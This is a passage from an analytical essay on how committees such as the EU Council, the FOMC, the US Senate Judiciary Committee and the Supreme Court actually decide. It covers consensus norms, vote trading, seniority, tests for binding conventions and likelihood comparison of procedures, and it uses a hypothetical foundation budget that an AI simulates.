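In 1,000 runs for each size of Council, the simulation produced consensus 85% of the time with both 15 and 25 members, compared with observed averages of 82% and 86%. With 12 members it predicted 89%, but the observed rate was 75% in 1994, the only year with data for a Council of that size. Häge reports that the model removes 95% of the prediction error, but he compares it with a coin toss that predicts consensus half the time. A flat guess of 82% for every year would have been closer on average to the three observed figures. Häge also says he designed the model to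 produce a high consensus rate. He did not design that rate to stay nearly constant as the number of members changes, so this result is a better test of the model. The Council's actual consensus rate did not fall after ten countries joined the EU at once in 2004, although one would expect so many newcomers to dilute a norm or make vote trades harder to arrange.

The batteries negotiation supports the account but also shows its limits. Governments disagreed about banning cadmium and about how many used batteries countries should have to collect. Over a few weeks their positions merged into three main groups with 117, 104 and 91 votes, when 90 were enough to block. The ministers then compromised, as the account predicts. But Belgium, Greece, Ireland and Italy abstained, so Häge's example of how consensus forms counts as a contested decision in the data.

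Häge also used his model to predict that the consensus rate would drop from 88% to 63% once the Lisbon Treaty lowered the voting threshold from 2014, making proposals easier to pass and harder to block. The rate has often been near 63% in recent years, but it did not drop by 25 points. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's yearly figures show opposition to around 30% of decisions in most years both before and after the change, so the rate was already well below 88%. States could ask for the old rule until 2017, which would have delayed any effect. The high opposition in 2018 and 2019 fits that timing, but it also fits the UK's departure, and it fell in 2020.

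Whether Häge is right matters for any simulation that changes the rules. Consensus that comes from a norm should survive a lower threshold, at least for a while, whereas consensus that comes from blocking groups should weaken as the threshold falls.

The account can't explain consensus in every committee. Under simple majority rule, the foundation needs four votes of seven to pass a budget and four to block one, so there can't be two rival blocking groups. If its members still insist on six votes, they must have another reason. If the bylaws required five votes, three members could block a budget, and groups of three and four would have to bargain with each other.

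### When members know who will read the record

The US Supreme Court's records allow a rare comparison of how the same people voted in private and in public. The justices vote at a private conference after hearing a case, and the Court later publishes its decision with any dissents. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001) compared the two in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, using the docket books in which Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888, recorded the conference votes. At least one justice dissented at conference in 40% of cases, but only 9% of the published decisions included a dissent. More than three-quarters of the divided cases became unanimous before publication.

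Epstein and colleagues see this as strong evidence of a consensus norm, under which justices kept their disagreement private. Some justices may have sincerely changed their minds. A justice who finds six colleagues on the other side has reason to reconsider, and the justice writing the opinion may have removed the passage that drew the objection. The Court's heavy caseload may also have discouraged dissents, which take time to write. But if justices had only been reconsidering the merits, a good number would probably have moved from the majority into dissent as well, and dissent would not have fallen so far. The published record alone would have suggested that the justices almost always agreed.

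The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, has twelve voting seats. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus*, compared transcripts of its meetings with its official votes. Under Alan Greenspan, who chaired it from 1987 to 2006, members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion but cast dissenting votes only about 7.5% of the time.

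Part of the gap may come from an unwritten limit. According to Gerlach-Kristen's *The Role of the Chairman in Setting Monetary Policy* (2008), former governor Laurence Meyer described an understanding that more than two dissents amounted to a rebellion against the chair. He compared it to musical chairs, with no seat left for a third dissenter. Gerlach-Kristen and Meade examined the reported limit in *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* (2010), using evidence from the Greenspan years.

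Counting dissents is a weak test of such a limit. If there were no limit, and each of the eleven members other than the chair dissented independently at 7.5% of meetings, three or more would dissent at about one meeting in 23, or roughly once every three years. A few years without three dissents at a meeting would therefore mean little. No meeting had three between November 1992 and August 2011, which is long enough to suggest a limit, although dissent was also rarer for much of that time. A better test would take the meetings at which three or more members objected in discussion and check whether only two voted against the chair. In August 2011 three members dissented and the chair, Ben Bernanke, stayed in office, so the limit was evidently not absolute even before dissent rose in 2025 and 2026.

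Staff had long taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members did not know until 1993 that the transcripts survived. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish transcripts after a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, coded discussions from 1989 to 1997 and found that members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals less often once they knew that the public would eventually read their words.

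Publication may not account for the whole decline, because the FOMC also began announcing its decisions in February 1994 and Greenspan's reputation was growing around the same time. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used text analysis to study the same episode. They found signs that members conformed more after 1993 but also prepared more carefully, and concluded that the second effect was probably larger. Publicity can therefore improve a discussion while making its record a less reliable guide to who disagreed.

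The EU Council has published its votes since 1993, and Novak argues that this discourages governments from voting against laws. When the Council later opened some of its sessions to the public, ministers began doing part of their bargaining over lunch.

If the foundation began sending its minutes to grantees five years ago, an AI that reads them should treat the older and newer minutes as different kinds of evidence. A drop in recorded objections after that date may mean only that members now object by phone.

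### Trading votes

A vote trade benefits the members who make it when each cares more about winning one decision than about losing another. Suppose three members of a grants subcommittee vote separately on two grants, one to repair a roof and one to house an archive. The table shows each member's gain or loss on a common scale if a grant passes. A grant that fails counts as zero.

| Member | Roof grant passes | Archive grant passes | Both pass |
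|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the members vote on each grant as they prefer, both fail by two votes to one. But A can promise to support the archive if B supports the roof. Both grants then pass by two to one, and A and B each gain 3. C loses 8, so the group as a whole is worse off by 2. If C had lost only 1 on each grant, the same trade would have left the group better off by 4. The votes would have been the same in both cases, so no one can tell from them whether a trade did harm.

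The trade can collapse in two ways. If the roof comes up first, B votes for it as promised, and A can then vote against the archive and end up with 5 instead of 3. B may foresee this and refuse to trade. C can also offer to vote for the archive if B votes against the roof. Only the archive would then pass, giving B 5 instead of 3 and cutting C's loss from 8 to 4. But A and C would both rather have neither grant, and they have the votes to defeat the archive. If they do, neither grant passes, and A and B again have a reason to trade.

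Casella and Palfrey (2019) show in *Trading Votes for Votes: A Dynamic Theory* that trading need not cycle if members exchange the votes themselves instead of promises. If members make any trade that benefits them immediately, then from any starting point, with any number of voters and issues, some series of trades leads to a stable allocation of votes, where nobody can arrange another profitable trade. In the example, A would hold two of the three votes on the roof and B two of the three on the archive, and C would have nothing to offer either of them. When any group may trade, it is also impossible to improve on the final outcome for some members without hurting others. This guarantee is weak because it holds here even though C loses more than A and B gain.

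In *Trading Votes for Votes: A Laboratory Study* (2021), Casella and Palfrey gave participants a payoff for each proposal and let them exchange votes before the count. Vote allocations moved toward stable ones, and the final allocations were broadly in line with the theory, but the results only weakly supported the step-by-step process that the theory assumes. A simulation of a trading committee may therefore predict roughly where the trades end without reproducing how members get there. Unlike the participants in the study, members of real committees can rarely hand over a vote and have to rely on each other's word.

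Vote trades are hard to identify from a voting record. In the example, A and B vote together twice and C loses twice, which would also happen if A and B were like-minded. To tell the difference, an observer needs other evidence of what each wanted.

Guerrero and Matter developed a method for detecting vote trading in large legislatures in *Uncovering Vote Trading through Networks and Computation* (2016). They look for votes that a legislator's own position would not predict, and treat each one as a possible favour to a colleague who benefits from it. If members are trading, the network of these favours should contain more returned favours than chance would produce. The method depends on predicting how each legislator would have voted without a trade. If that prediction comes from the same roll calls, two members who trade constantly will look like allies, and the method will miss their favours.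 Members can also return a favour with something other than a vote, such as a committee seat or silence when a colleague asks for unanimous consent.

Trades within a single proposal produce no unusual votes. If A and B put the roof and the archive into one bill, each prefers the bill to nothing and votes for it sincerely.

For such cases, Häge suggests looking at how positions move during the negotiation. Two sides that trade should move at about the same time, each conceding on a different issue, and meet at a combination that neither had proposed. But in his own model, a small group moves to the position of a larger one nearby. Testing this requires successive drafts or notes of who wanted what and when. A committee of seven is more likely to have those than the thousands of roll calls a network method needs.

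Members often exchange favours without agreeing on a definite trade. Novak, Rozenberg and Bendjaballah describe governments that go along with colleagues on matters they care little about and expect the same in return later. The official record shows these exchanges as unanimous votes, so a committee whose members frequently exchange favours can have the same minutes as one with a strong consensus norm.

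### Seniority in appointments

Seniority is the easiest of these practices to detect when it governs who gets a post, because lists of members and their years of service are usually public. In *The Growth of the Seniority System in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Polsby, Gallaher and Rundquist (1969) checked whether each committee chair appointed from 1881 to 1963 was the majority-party member with the longest unbroken service on that committee. In the 1880s, about 60% of appointments passed over that member. The share fell unevenly to below 1% in the 1950s.

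No standing rule required the House to follow seniority. Until 1911 the Speaker appointed the committees and could use chairs to reward allies. After members took that power away, the parties needed another way to choose, and using seniority avoided a fight over every post.

A simple count of exceptions to seniority can mislead. Polsby and colleagues separated cases in which the senior member received nothing from those in which that member got an equally good post elsewhere. In the second kind, the party broke the pattern but still honored its obligation to the senior member. Even a perfect record doesn't prove that the party felt bound by seniority, since a party that liked its senior members would have appointed them anyway.

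The practice later weakened quickly in the House. In January 1975 the Democrats, with many newly elected members, voted out three long-serving chairs: Wright Patman, W. R. Poage and F. Edward Hébert. Most of the other chairs were still the most senior Democrats on their committees, so a count of appointments would have shown only a small change. But every chair now knew that the party could remove them. After Republicans won the House in 1994, their leader Newt Gingrich passed over senior members for several important chairs, and the House limited chairs to six years.

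### Deference in discussion

A committee can make its longest-serving member chair without deferring to the chair's opinions, and the two practices affect the foundation's budget differently. If seniority only determines who becomes chair, and only the chair can make proposals, the member at 80 gets 80 under majority rule, as before. Suppose instead that anyone may propose an amendment, but members will not oppose the chair over a difference of 20 or less. The chair can then propose 70, and the members at 50, 60 and 70 will accept it. Without that deference, the committee would have settled on 50.

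Evidence of this second effect has to come from records of the discussion, not lists of appointments. The FOMC's transcripts have made its chair the best-documented example, although a chair also has rank and may not have long service. Gerlach-Kristen cites an estimate by Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004) that the chair's views carried a weight of 40 to 50% in the committee's decisions, compared with about 8% for an equal share among twelve members.

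Deference may explain only part of that influence. The chair may understand the economy better, in which case colleagues who follow are responding to a good argument. The chair also guides the discussion and sums it up. Gerlach-Kristen separates these abilities from the authority of the position. Romer and Romer (2003) provide some evidence for the role of authority. In her summary, they found that even chairs who weren't known as especially able policymakers were influential.

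Her model also shows how unanimity can mislead an observer about the chair's power. She imagines a committee of three in which the chair thinks the best interest rate is 1.70%, J thinks it is 2.15% and K thinks it is 2.30%. Rates move in steps of 0.25 percentage points. If each member votes for the step nearest their own view, 2.25% wins by two votes to one. If J and K will instead accept any proposal within 0.20 points of their own view, the chair can propose 2.00%, which passes with J's support and K's dissent. That dissent would be a sign that the chair was getting more of what they wanted. If the chair wants everyone's support, the lowest rate they can propose is 2.25%. A unanimous vote for 2.25% could therefore come from a committee that defers to its chair, if the chair values unity enough to give up the lower rate.

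Speaking order can also help show whether members are deferring to seniority. Greenspan usually gave his recommendation at the start of the policy discussion, while Bernanke tended to speak last. When a senior member speaks first and the others agree, they may be deferring or may have held the same view all along. When the senior member speaks last, the others have already stated their positions, so it is easier to identify anyone who then changes theirs. Even this fails if the chair has canvassed everyone beforehand, as in Gerlach-Kristen's model. The chair's proposal then already reflects what the others will accept, and members who seem to follow the chair may have influenced the proposal.

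## Telling a binding convention from a habit

Minutes and voting records can show that a committee does something regularly, but not whether its members feel bound to keep doing it. If a committee has met every Tuesday for ten years, but members accept a move to Thursday with enough notice and come, meeting on Tuesdays is a habit. In the same ten years the chair may have forced a vote on a split question three times, and each time the losers complained for months until the chair apologised. Waiting for agreement is then a convention, even though the chair has broken it three times.

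The foundation's chair will settle for 40 instead of 80 only if waiting for six votes is a convention. Suppose the minutes show twenty budgets in a row with at least six supporters. A convention would produce that record, but so would twenty easy decisions, or the bargaining between blocking groups that Häge thinks explains consensus in the EU Council. None of these votes shows what the chair would do if waiting for six votes meant giving up half the money.

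### Four tests

In *The Law and the Constitution* (fifth edition, 1959), the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings asks three questions to decide whether a political practice has become a rule of the constitution: what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. One precedent with a good reason may be enough, but a long string of precedents without a reason establishes nothing unless the people concerned clearly regarded themselves as bound.

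The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from habits in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The members of a group may all go to the cinema every week, but someone who stays at home has done nothing wrong. If the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, its members criticise a man who keeps his on, and they generally accept that his breach justifies the criticism. For the rule to exist, at least some members must also treat the practice as a standard for everyone, including themselves. Hart didn't think they had to feel compelled to follow it.

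In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis starts from coordination problems, where people mainly want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do it. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got busy signals, so one had to ring while the other waited. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. For Lewis, a regularity is a convention only if nearly everyone follows it, expects others to, and wants any one more person to follow it as long as the rest do. People must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and there must be another regularity that they would have been just as willing to follow if everyone else had. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so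 on.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Because this preference is conditional, a norm can exist in a group that isn't currently following it.

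### Where the tests disagree

Meeting on Tuesdays is a convention in Lewis's sense, because each member wants to come on the day the others come, and Wednesday would have done as well. It is not a social rule in Hart's sense, because nobody resents a change. If "convention" means a practice whose breach members criticise or punish, it is therefore closer to Hart's social rules and Bicchieri's social norms than to Lewis's conventions, many of which are habits.

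The six-vote practice fails Lewis's test because the chair would gain by breaking it even if everyone else kept to it, so it does not solve a coordination problem. Lewis's test picks out practices that hardly anyone has a motive to break, and a system can usually rely on those without further inquiry. The other three tests can identify practices that restrain people who do have a motive to break them.

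Only Jennings asks for a good reason for the practice. Suppose the foundation's members insist on reading the previous minutes aloud and rebuke anyone who suggests skipping it, though nobody remembers why they started. Hart and Bicchieri would count this as a rule. Jennings would too, but only if the members clearly believed it bound them.

Hart's and Bicchieri's tests can give different results when members misjudge one another's views. Suppose each of the seven privately thinks six votes is too many, but believes the others would be furious with a chair who settled for four. The practice meets Bicchieri's conditions, and the budget stays at 40, but the practice fails Hart's test because nobody accepts the standard. A system that interviewed the members privately about their own views would wrongly predict 80, at least until the members told one another what they thought. Extended deliberation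 might lead them to do that, so simulating it could remove a norm that still governs the real committee.

### The blue slip

When a president nominates a federal judge, the chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee sends a blue form to the two senators from the nominee's state. A senator who objects returns it with a negative answer or doesn't return it. The practice dates from at least 1917, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Blue Slip Process for U.S. Circuit and District Court Nominations (1917-Present)* (2025). The practice isn't in the committee's rules, so each chair decides how much an objection counts.

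| Years | Chair | Could one home-state senator's objection stop a nominee? |
|---|---|---|
| 1917–1955 | Several | Not automatically |
| 1956–1978 | Eastland | Yes |
| 1979–1986 | Kennedy, then Thurmond | Not automatically |
| 1987–1988 | Biden | Uncertain |
| 1989–1992 | Biden | Not if the president had consulted both senators |
| 1993–1994 | Biden | Uncertain |
| 1995–2000 | Hatch | Yes |
| 2001–2002 | Leahy | Yes |
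| 2003–2004 | Hatch | Not automatically |
| 2005–2016 | Specter, Leahy, then Grassley | Yes |
| Since 2017 | Grassley, Graham, Durbin, then Grassley again | Yes for district courts, no for appeals courts |

Counting outcomes would miss most of these changes, because the blue slip looks like a veto in the record even for years when it wasn't one. The Congressional Research Service found only four nominees from 1956 to 2016 whom the Senate confirmed without the support of both home-state senators, although an objection was not an automatic veto in at least 14 of those years. From 1917 to 1955, no chair treated an objection as an automatic veto, yet the researchers found only one nomination that the committee acted on despite a home-state senator's objection, and the Senate rejected that nominee.

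Cases where the practice worked against the chair are more informative. Orrin Hatch, a Republican, let objections stop President Clinton's nominees. But in 2003 and 2004, under a Republican president, his committee held hearings and votes on five of the 13 nominees who faced objections. Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, required both slips under George W. Bush, which suited his party. He kept the requirement under Barack Obama, a fellow Democrat, when it held up at least 11 nominees. His decision to keep it under Obama is better evidence that he felt bound. Arlen Specter also advanced nobody without both slips in 2005 and 2006, but a senior Republican aide said he began with the easy nominees and ran out of time for the others.

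In July 2025 President Trump publicly called on the chair, Chuck Grassley, to end the blue slip custom. Democrats were using it to block Trump's choices for judges and for US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. Grassley told a hearing that he was "offended" by the president's words, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grassley ‘Offended’ by Trump Call to End Nominations Custom* (2025). He also defended the blue slip on practical grounds, arguing that without it the president's choices would fail in committee anyway, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

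By June 2026, Grassley was complaining about the Democrats. In *Grassley Drills Into Democrats for Bad-Faith Obstruction of Blue Slips* (2026), he said that senators from the opposing party had returned hundreds of slips under the previous two administrations but very few in Trump's second term. He warned that the practice could survive only with "good faith on all sides".

After Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November 2026 elections, the party hurried to confirm judges before January, and the objections that mattered now came from Republicans. John Cornyn of Texas refused to return a blue slip for Elliot Gaiser, a Justice Department official, and Trump called on the Senate to override him. On 30 November the White House withdrew Gaiser and nominated someone Cornyn supported (Associated Press, *Trump withdraws judge nomination after outgoing Texas Sen. John Cornyn objected*,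 2026). Alan Armstrong, who held his Oklahoma seat only temporarily, first approved Zachary West and then turned against him, which delayed the nomination for weeks. West cleared the committee the day after Armstrong's elected successor took office, so the right to object evidently belongs to whoever holds the seat.

The most revealing case was a nomination to an appeals court, where the chair's policy gave home-state senators no veto. Arkansas's two senators, both Republicans, opposed the nominee, Lee Rudofsky. Cornyn and Thom Tillis of North Carolina told Grassley they would vote against Rudofsky in committee, and the White House withdrew the nomination, according to the Associated Press's *White House faces unusual obstacle on confirming Trump judges*. Tillis said he wasn't judging the nominee but "calling a foul on a process".

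For district courts, the blue slip passes Jennings's test. Chairs of both parties have kept it even when it hurt their own side, and they justify it by saying that senators should have a say over judges in their states. The case is weakest on whether chairs believe they are bound, because every chair claims the power to set the policy. But a chair who announces a new policy for all nominees differs from one who ignores the current policy to get a particular nominee through. For appeals courts, the practice fails the test because chairs of both parties have declined to require the slips since 2017.

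Under Hart's test, the district-court practice is a rule among senators because they criticise colleagues and presidents who ignore it, and other senators consider the criticism fair. The White House's retreat is weaker evidence, because Tillis and Cornyn had enough votes in committee to sink a nominee, and the White House may have been giving in to that threat rather than accepting a rebuke. Both men also had quarrels with Trump, but they were leaving the Senate and could expect little in return for defending the senators from Arkansas. Their intervention suggests a narrower rule for appeals courts, that a president should not override home-state senators of his own party.

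The blue slip fails Lewis's test for both kinds of court because it is an exchange of restraint over time, not a solution to a coordination problem. A chair with the votes to confirm a nominee often gains by ignoring an objection, but accepts it because other senators may one day ignore the chair's.

By Bicchieri's test, the blue slip is a binding convention for district court nominees, but it could still break down. Grassley's talk of good faith is very close to her conditional preference, since he will keep the practice if the other side does. In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Xiao ran experiments in which participants divided money with a stranger. When what others did conflicted with what others thought right, participants followed what others did. If senators behave the same way, continuing to praise the blue slip won't preserve it once they stop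 expecting the other party to use it fairly.

The same committee set aside other customs that November. It normally held nomination hearings every other week unless the minority agreed to go faster, and waited 28 days after receiving a nominee's questionnaire. McNeil (2026), in *Republicans are set to violate more norms*, reported plans to break both customs. Democrats objected, and a spokesperson for Dick Durbin, their senior member on the committee, said the change would let Democrats move faster in future. These customs protected the minority, which didn't have the votes to punish a breach, whereas the blue slip also protected Republicans, two of whom had the votes to do so.

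### The rule of four

The US Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and it takes one if four of the nine justices vote to hear it. No statute or published Court rule requires this. When the justices asked Congress for more control over their caseload in 1924, they described the practice in testimony, and Congress gave them that control the next year.

The rule of four easily passes Jennings's test. It has a century of precedents, and in many of them five justices heard a case they had voted not to hear. It also has a reason, which is to keep a bare majority from deciding alone which disputes deserve attention.

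The best evidence under Hart's test comes from a 1957 disagreement in *Rogers v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* and its companion cases. Felix Frankfurter thought such injury claims did not merit the Court's time, and he refused to vote on their outcome even after four colleagues had taken the cases. John Marshall Harlan agreed that the Court should not have taken them, but he wrote that respecting the rule meant treating a case as properly before the Court once four justices had accepted it, unless something new came to light. Both took for granted that four votes could bring a case before the Court, though they disagreed about what the rule required. In a 1983 lecture, *The Life Span of a Judge-Made Rule*, Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that the Court might consider requiring five votes. The justices could make that change together, but none of them claims that five justices may ignore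 the rule in a case they dislike.

It is unclear whether the rule of four passes Lewis's test. The justices need some agreed threshold, and three or five votes would also work, but in a particular case the five who voted against hearing it may want the others to set the rule aside. Bicchieri's conditions appear to hold, but outsiders have to infer this because the justices vote in private and their papers become public only years later, if at all.

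Justices sometimes cast a fifth vote to delay an execution, a related practice that looks much more like a habit. Granting a hearing takes four votes but stopping an execution takes five, so a prisoner can be granted a hearing and die before it takes place. In 1990 no justice supplied the fifth vote for James Smith, and Texas executed him although four justices had voted to hear the case. In 2016 Chief Justice John Roberts cast a fifth vote to delay an execution in Alabama and described it as a courtesy.

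| Test | Blue slip, district courts | Blue slip, appeals courts since 2017 | Rule of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Hart | Pass, among senators | Pass only for senators of the president's party | Pass, with its scope in dispute |
| Lewis | Fail | Fail | Doubtful |
| Bicchieri | Pass, but weakening | Pass only for senators of the president's party | Probable pass |

### Conventions in court

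Judges have had to apply such tests. In 1981 Canada's federal government wanted the British Parliament to amend Canada's constitution, which only Britain could then do. Eight of the ten provinces objected. In the *Patriation Reference*, the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that no law required the provinces' consent. It also held, by six to three, that a convention required "a substantial degree" of provincial consent.

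On the second question, the majority applied Jennings's test and found a convention. Earlier governments had obtained the provinces' agreement before changing their powers, federal ministers had acknowledged the principle in a 1965 white paper, and the reason for the rule was Canada's federal structure. The majority declined to say how many provinces had to agree, but said that two were not enough. The three dissenters thought a rule that vague could not be a convention.

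The Court offered no remedy for a breach, but its opinion led the federal government to negotiate again and reach a deal with nine provinces. Quebec, the tenth, then claimed that a convention gave it a veto. It could point to constitutional proposals that governments had abandoned after Quebec refused them. The Court rejected the claim in 1982 because, although the abandoned proposals showed a pattern, Quebec hadn't shown that the other governments ever accepted its veto as binding.

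The UK Supreme Court was more reserved in *Miller* (2017), a case about leaving the European Union. Under the Sewel convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on matters devolved to a legislature such as the Scottish Parliament without that legislature's consent. Parliament had written this into a statute in 2016, but the judges unanimously held that the statute recognised the convention without making it a legal rule. Courts could note that a convention existed but could not rule on its scope or operation, because judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions". In 2018 the Scottish Parliament refused consent to the law on withdrawal, and the UK Parliament passed it anyway. Ministers argued that the circumstances were not normal, which is some evidence that they still recognised the convention, since people who think a rule has lapsed rarely bother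 to claim an exception to it.

The foundation's six-vote practice could have the same status. The member who wants 30 probably couldn't sue a chair who passed 80 with four votes, but that doesn't make a budget of 80 likely, because the chair may stop at 40 if they expect colleagues to resign or refuse future cooperation. An AI would therefore learn more from a rebuke in the minutes for an earlier breach than from the absence of a legal remedy.

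### Announcing that a convention is over

Members sometimes declare that a practice has ended. In 1966 the governments of what is now the EU settled a French boycott with the Luxembourg Compromise. Under it, ministers would try to find solutions everyone could accept when very important interests were at stake, even where the treaty allowed a qualified majority to decide. France thought discussion must then continue until all agreed, and the text recorded that the other governments disagreed. Most historians hold that the compromise still gave each government a veto in practice. At a Paris summit in December 1974, the heads of government announced that it was necessary to "renounce the practice" of making every decision depend on unanimous consent.

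Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, tested whether the announcement changed anything. They had reason to expect a change, because the governments broadly agreed on the aim and the European Commission supported it. They collected 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, 785 from before the summit and 831 from after it.

If the announcement had worked, the Commission should have based more proposals on treaty articles that allowed majority voting, but it based fewer on them. Governments should also have become more willing to accept those articles. In disputes over farm tariffs, they switched ten of eleven such proposals to an article requiring unanimity before the summit and nine of ten after it. In one tariff negotiation in 1975, a Commission official wrote that the prospect of a vote had made Ireland more flexible, and he connected this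 to the summit. But the archives show that ministers adopted the measure under the unanimity article, with higher duties on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed, probably as concessions to Ireland.

Finally, proposals open to majority voting should have started to pass faster after the summit. Golub and Ovádek estimated the rate at which ministers adopted proposals that were still pending. Before the summit, majority voting raised that rate by nearly 30% after three weeks of negotiation and by 125% after a year, compared with unanimity. The effect was about the same after the summit. If every government had held a veto, the treaty's voting rule should have made little difference before 1974. Golub and Ovádek conclude that "there was nothing to renounce".

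That conclusion may be too strong. The treaty reserved unanimity for some subjects, so proposals open to a majority vote may have passed faster partly because they were less sensitive. The estimates control for the type of law, consultation of the European Parliament and differences among the governments, but not for everything that makes a proposal hard to agree on. The data also begin seven years after the Luxembourg Compromise, so they can't show what it changed. The tariff disputes do support the conclusion in one respect. If an informal veto had made majority voting harmless, governments would have had less reason to keep switching proposals to the unanimity article.

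Governments at the time believed that other governments were abusing the veto, but a Commission paper prepared for the summit found that veto threats were improperly blocking only five proposals. Committee members can evidently be wrong about their own conventions, so their testimony needs checking against decisions. The announcement also gave governments no clear new expectation. It set aside the practice "whatever their respective positions" on the 1966 text, and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that nothing about the compromise had changed.

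The study therefore can't show whether an announcement would end a convention that binds people. Grassley's 2017 change to the blue slip is a better example of an announcement that did, at least in part. He controlled the committee's agenda and could act on the new policy alone, and later chairs from both parties kept it. But Rudofsky's withdrawal nine years later suggests that senators still expected presidents to defer to home-state members of their own party. If the foundation's chair announces that four votes are now enough, the members at 20 and 30 may likewise go on punishing any chair who relies on four. The first budget that only four or five members support will be better evidence of whether the convention has ended than the announcement.

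## Comparing candidate procedures with past decisions

Committee members can be wrong about how their own committee decides, so an AI has to check each candidate procedure against the committee's past decisions. The usual method is to write each procedure as a model that predicts a decision from the members' preferences and the status quo. The analyst allows for some error, then calculates how probable the actual decisions would have been under each model, which is called the model's likelihood. If a model contains an unknown quantity, such as the distance between two members' views, the analyst chooses the value that gives the highest likelihood, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

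### Three procedures and one past budget

For the foundation's seven members, three of the candidate procedures predict relief budgets of 40 (consensus), 50 (median) and 80 (chair). Suppose the committee has faced this choice once before, with the same preferences and status quo of 20, and settled on 43.

None of the procedures predicts exactly 43, but real committees round figures and misjudge what colleagues will accept. Suppose decisions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the correct prediction, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two in three fall within 10 of it. The likelihood of a decision that misses the prediction by *d* is then proportional to exp(−*d*²/200), where 200 is twice the square of the standard deviation.

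| Candidate procedure | Prediction | Distance from 43 | exp(−*d*²/200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (six votes) | 40 | 3 | 0.956 |
| Median (open amendment) | 50 | 7 | 0.783 |
| Chair (take it or leave it) | 80 | 37 | 0.001 |

A budget of 43 is about 900 times as likely under the consensus procedure as under the chair procedure, which nearly rules out the chair procedure. But it is only 1.22 times as likely under consensus as under the median procedure. An observer who first thought the three procedures equally probable should now give consensus 55%, the median 45% and the chair less than 0.1%.

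The likelihoods of independent decisions multiply. One budget of 43 favours consensus over the median by a ratio of exactly exp(0.2), so ten independent budgets of 43 would favour it by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. There would still be roughly one chance in eight that the median procedure is the right one.

Ten decisions are rarely independent, though. If the members treated the first budget as a precedent and copied it nine times, the ten would contain little more information than one. The result also depends on the assumed error. With a standard deviation of 5, a single budget of 43 favours consensus by 2.2 to 1, but with a standard deviation of 20 it does so by only 1.05 to 1. An analyst can estimate the error from the scatter of many decisions, but largely has to guess it when there are only one or two.

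### Decisions that separate the procedures

Some past decisions are much more informative than others. The table shows the predicted outcome under each procedure for the same seven members with different status quos.

| Status quo | Consensus | Median | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

When the status quo is 30, the members at 20 and 30 both refuse any increase, so a chair who needs six votes can't pass one. The consensus and median predictions are then 20 apart, compared with 10 when the status quo is 20. With normal errors, the strength of the evidence grows on average with the square of that gap, so one decision from a status quo of 30 provides about as much evidence as four from a status quo of 20. When the status quo is 10, both procedures predict 50, so no number of such decisions could distinguish them.

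An AI reading the foundation's minutes should therefore look first for years in which the fund started at a level that at least one member disliked. A budget that stayed at 30 when four members wanted at least 50 would be strong evidence of a consensus norm, even though the committee took no action.

### Five central banks

Interest-rate committees are well suited to this method because they meet several times a year, they choose a single number, and the status quo is the current rate. In *Monetary Policy by Committee*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010) compared four procedures using the decisions of the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, Sweden's Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. They estimated a model of each procedure by maximum likelihood.

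The committee always sets the rate that the median member wants in the simple majority model, and the rate that the chair wants in the dictator model. In both models, the committee's rate should move whenever economic news changes the rate that one person wants.

The consensus model requires a supermajority for any change, so there is a range of rates that the committee can't change. Suppose an increase needs the support of a member who wants 2%, and a cut needs the support of one who wants 3%. A current rate of 2.5% then stays in place, because the first member would block an increase and the second would block a cut. From 1%, the committee raises the rate only to 2%, and from 4% it cuts only to 3%. In the agenda-setting model, where the chair controls what the committee votes on, the rate also stays in place if it is between the chair's preferred rate and the median member's. But when the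 current rate is far outside that range, the chair can move the outcome toward their own preference, as the foundation's chair does in getting 80.

The consensus model fitted best for all five banks, although their formal procedures differ considerably. The Bank of England's committee decides by majority vote, with one vote per member, while the Bank of Canada's Governing Council decides by consensus. Gerlach-Kristen points out that the European Central Bank's statute allows its council to vote. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia conclude that the committees share unwritten rules and informal procedures that lead them to equivalent decisions. If so, someone modelling the Bank of England's committee from its written rules alone would have chosen the median model, which fits worse. Researchers have since used the consensus model as a benchmark for committees simulated with language models.

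The test can only rank the models included in it. A central bank may leave its rate unchanged because members disagree, because they are unsure about the economy, or because they don't want to reverse a decision a month later. Rate stickiness from any cause improves the fit of a model that predicts sticky rates.

### How much the Federal Reserve's chair decides

The FOMC always adopts its chair's proposal, usually with few dissents. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) argue in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* that this is because the chair designs proposals that will pass, although it looks as if the chair controls the committee.

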